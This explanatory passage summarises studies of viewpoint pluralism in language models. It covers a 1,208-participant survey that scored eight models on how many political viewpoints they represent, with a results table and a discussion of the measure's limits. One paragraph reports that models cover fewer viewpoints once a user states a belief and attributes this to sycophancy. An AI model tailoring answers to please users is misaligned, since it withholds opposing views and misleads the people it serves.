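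The largest test described here, in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used 60 questions about politics and values and a sample of 1,208 Americans representative in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant considered three of the questions. For each one, they wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight models represented their perspective. The models were current in early 2025 and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

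The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar viewpoints. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the response an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

| | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of people |
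|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering only the largest group's viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Viewpoints covered by at least one model | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored lower than a response that satisfied only the largest group. The models often failed to satisfy even the majority, so they weren't just repeating its view. On gun control, the participants formed six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which together included about 66% of participants, and the other seven models covered none.

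These scores probably understate how many views the models mentioned. If a response gives equal space to six positions, everyone might feel only partly represented and rate it 3, and the response would then score zero. The unweighted score also counts very small groups as full viewpoints. Each question had about 60 participants, and the published results imply that some groups contained only one person. A perfect score of 1 is therefore not a realistic target.

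A bland response can seem neutral and still leave out most people's reasons. Across the seven models and 15 political questions shared with an earlier study of political slant, models that represented more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has stated a belief, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An adviser that agreed with everyone would preserve the disagreement in a population, but each user would hear less of opposing views.

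Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid false balance by stating how much support each answer has. That could also put pressure on people with minority views, since participants in Chen, Shin and colleagues' experiment were more likely to waver when they learned that most others disagreed with them. A model that accurately reported a 70/30 split to millions of users might therefore make the split more lopsided.
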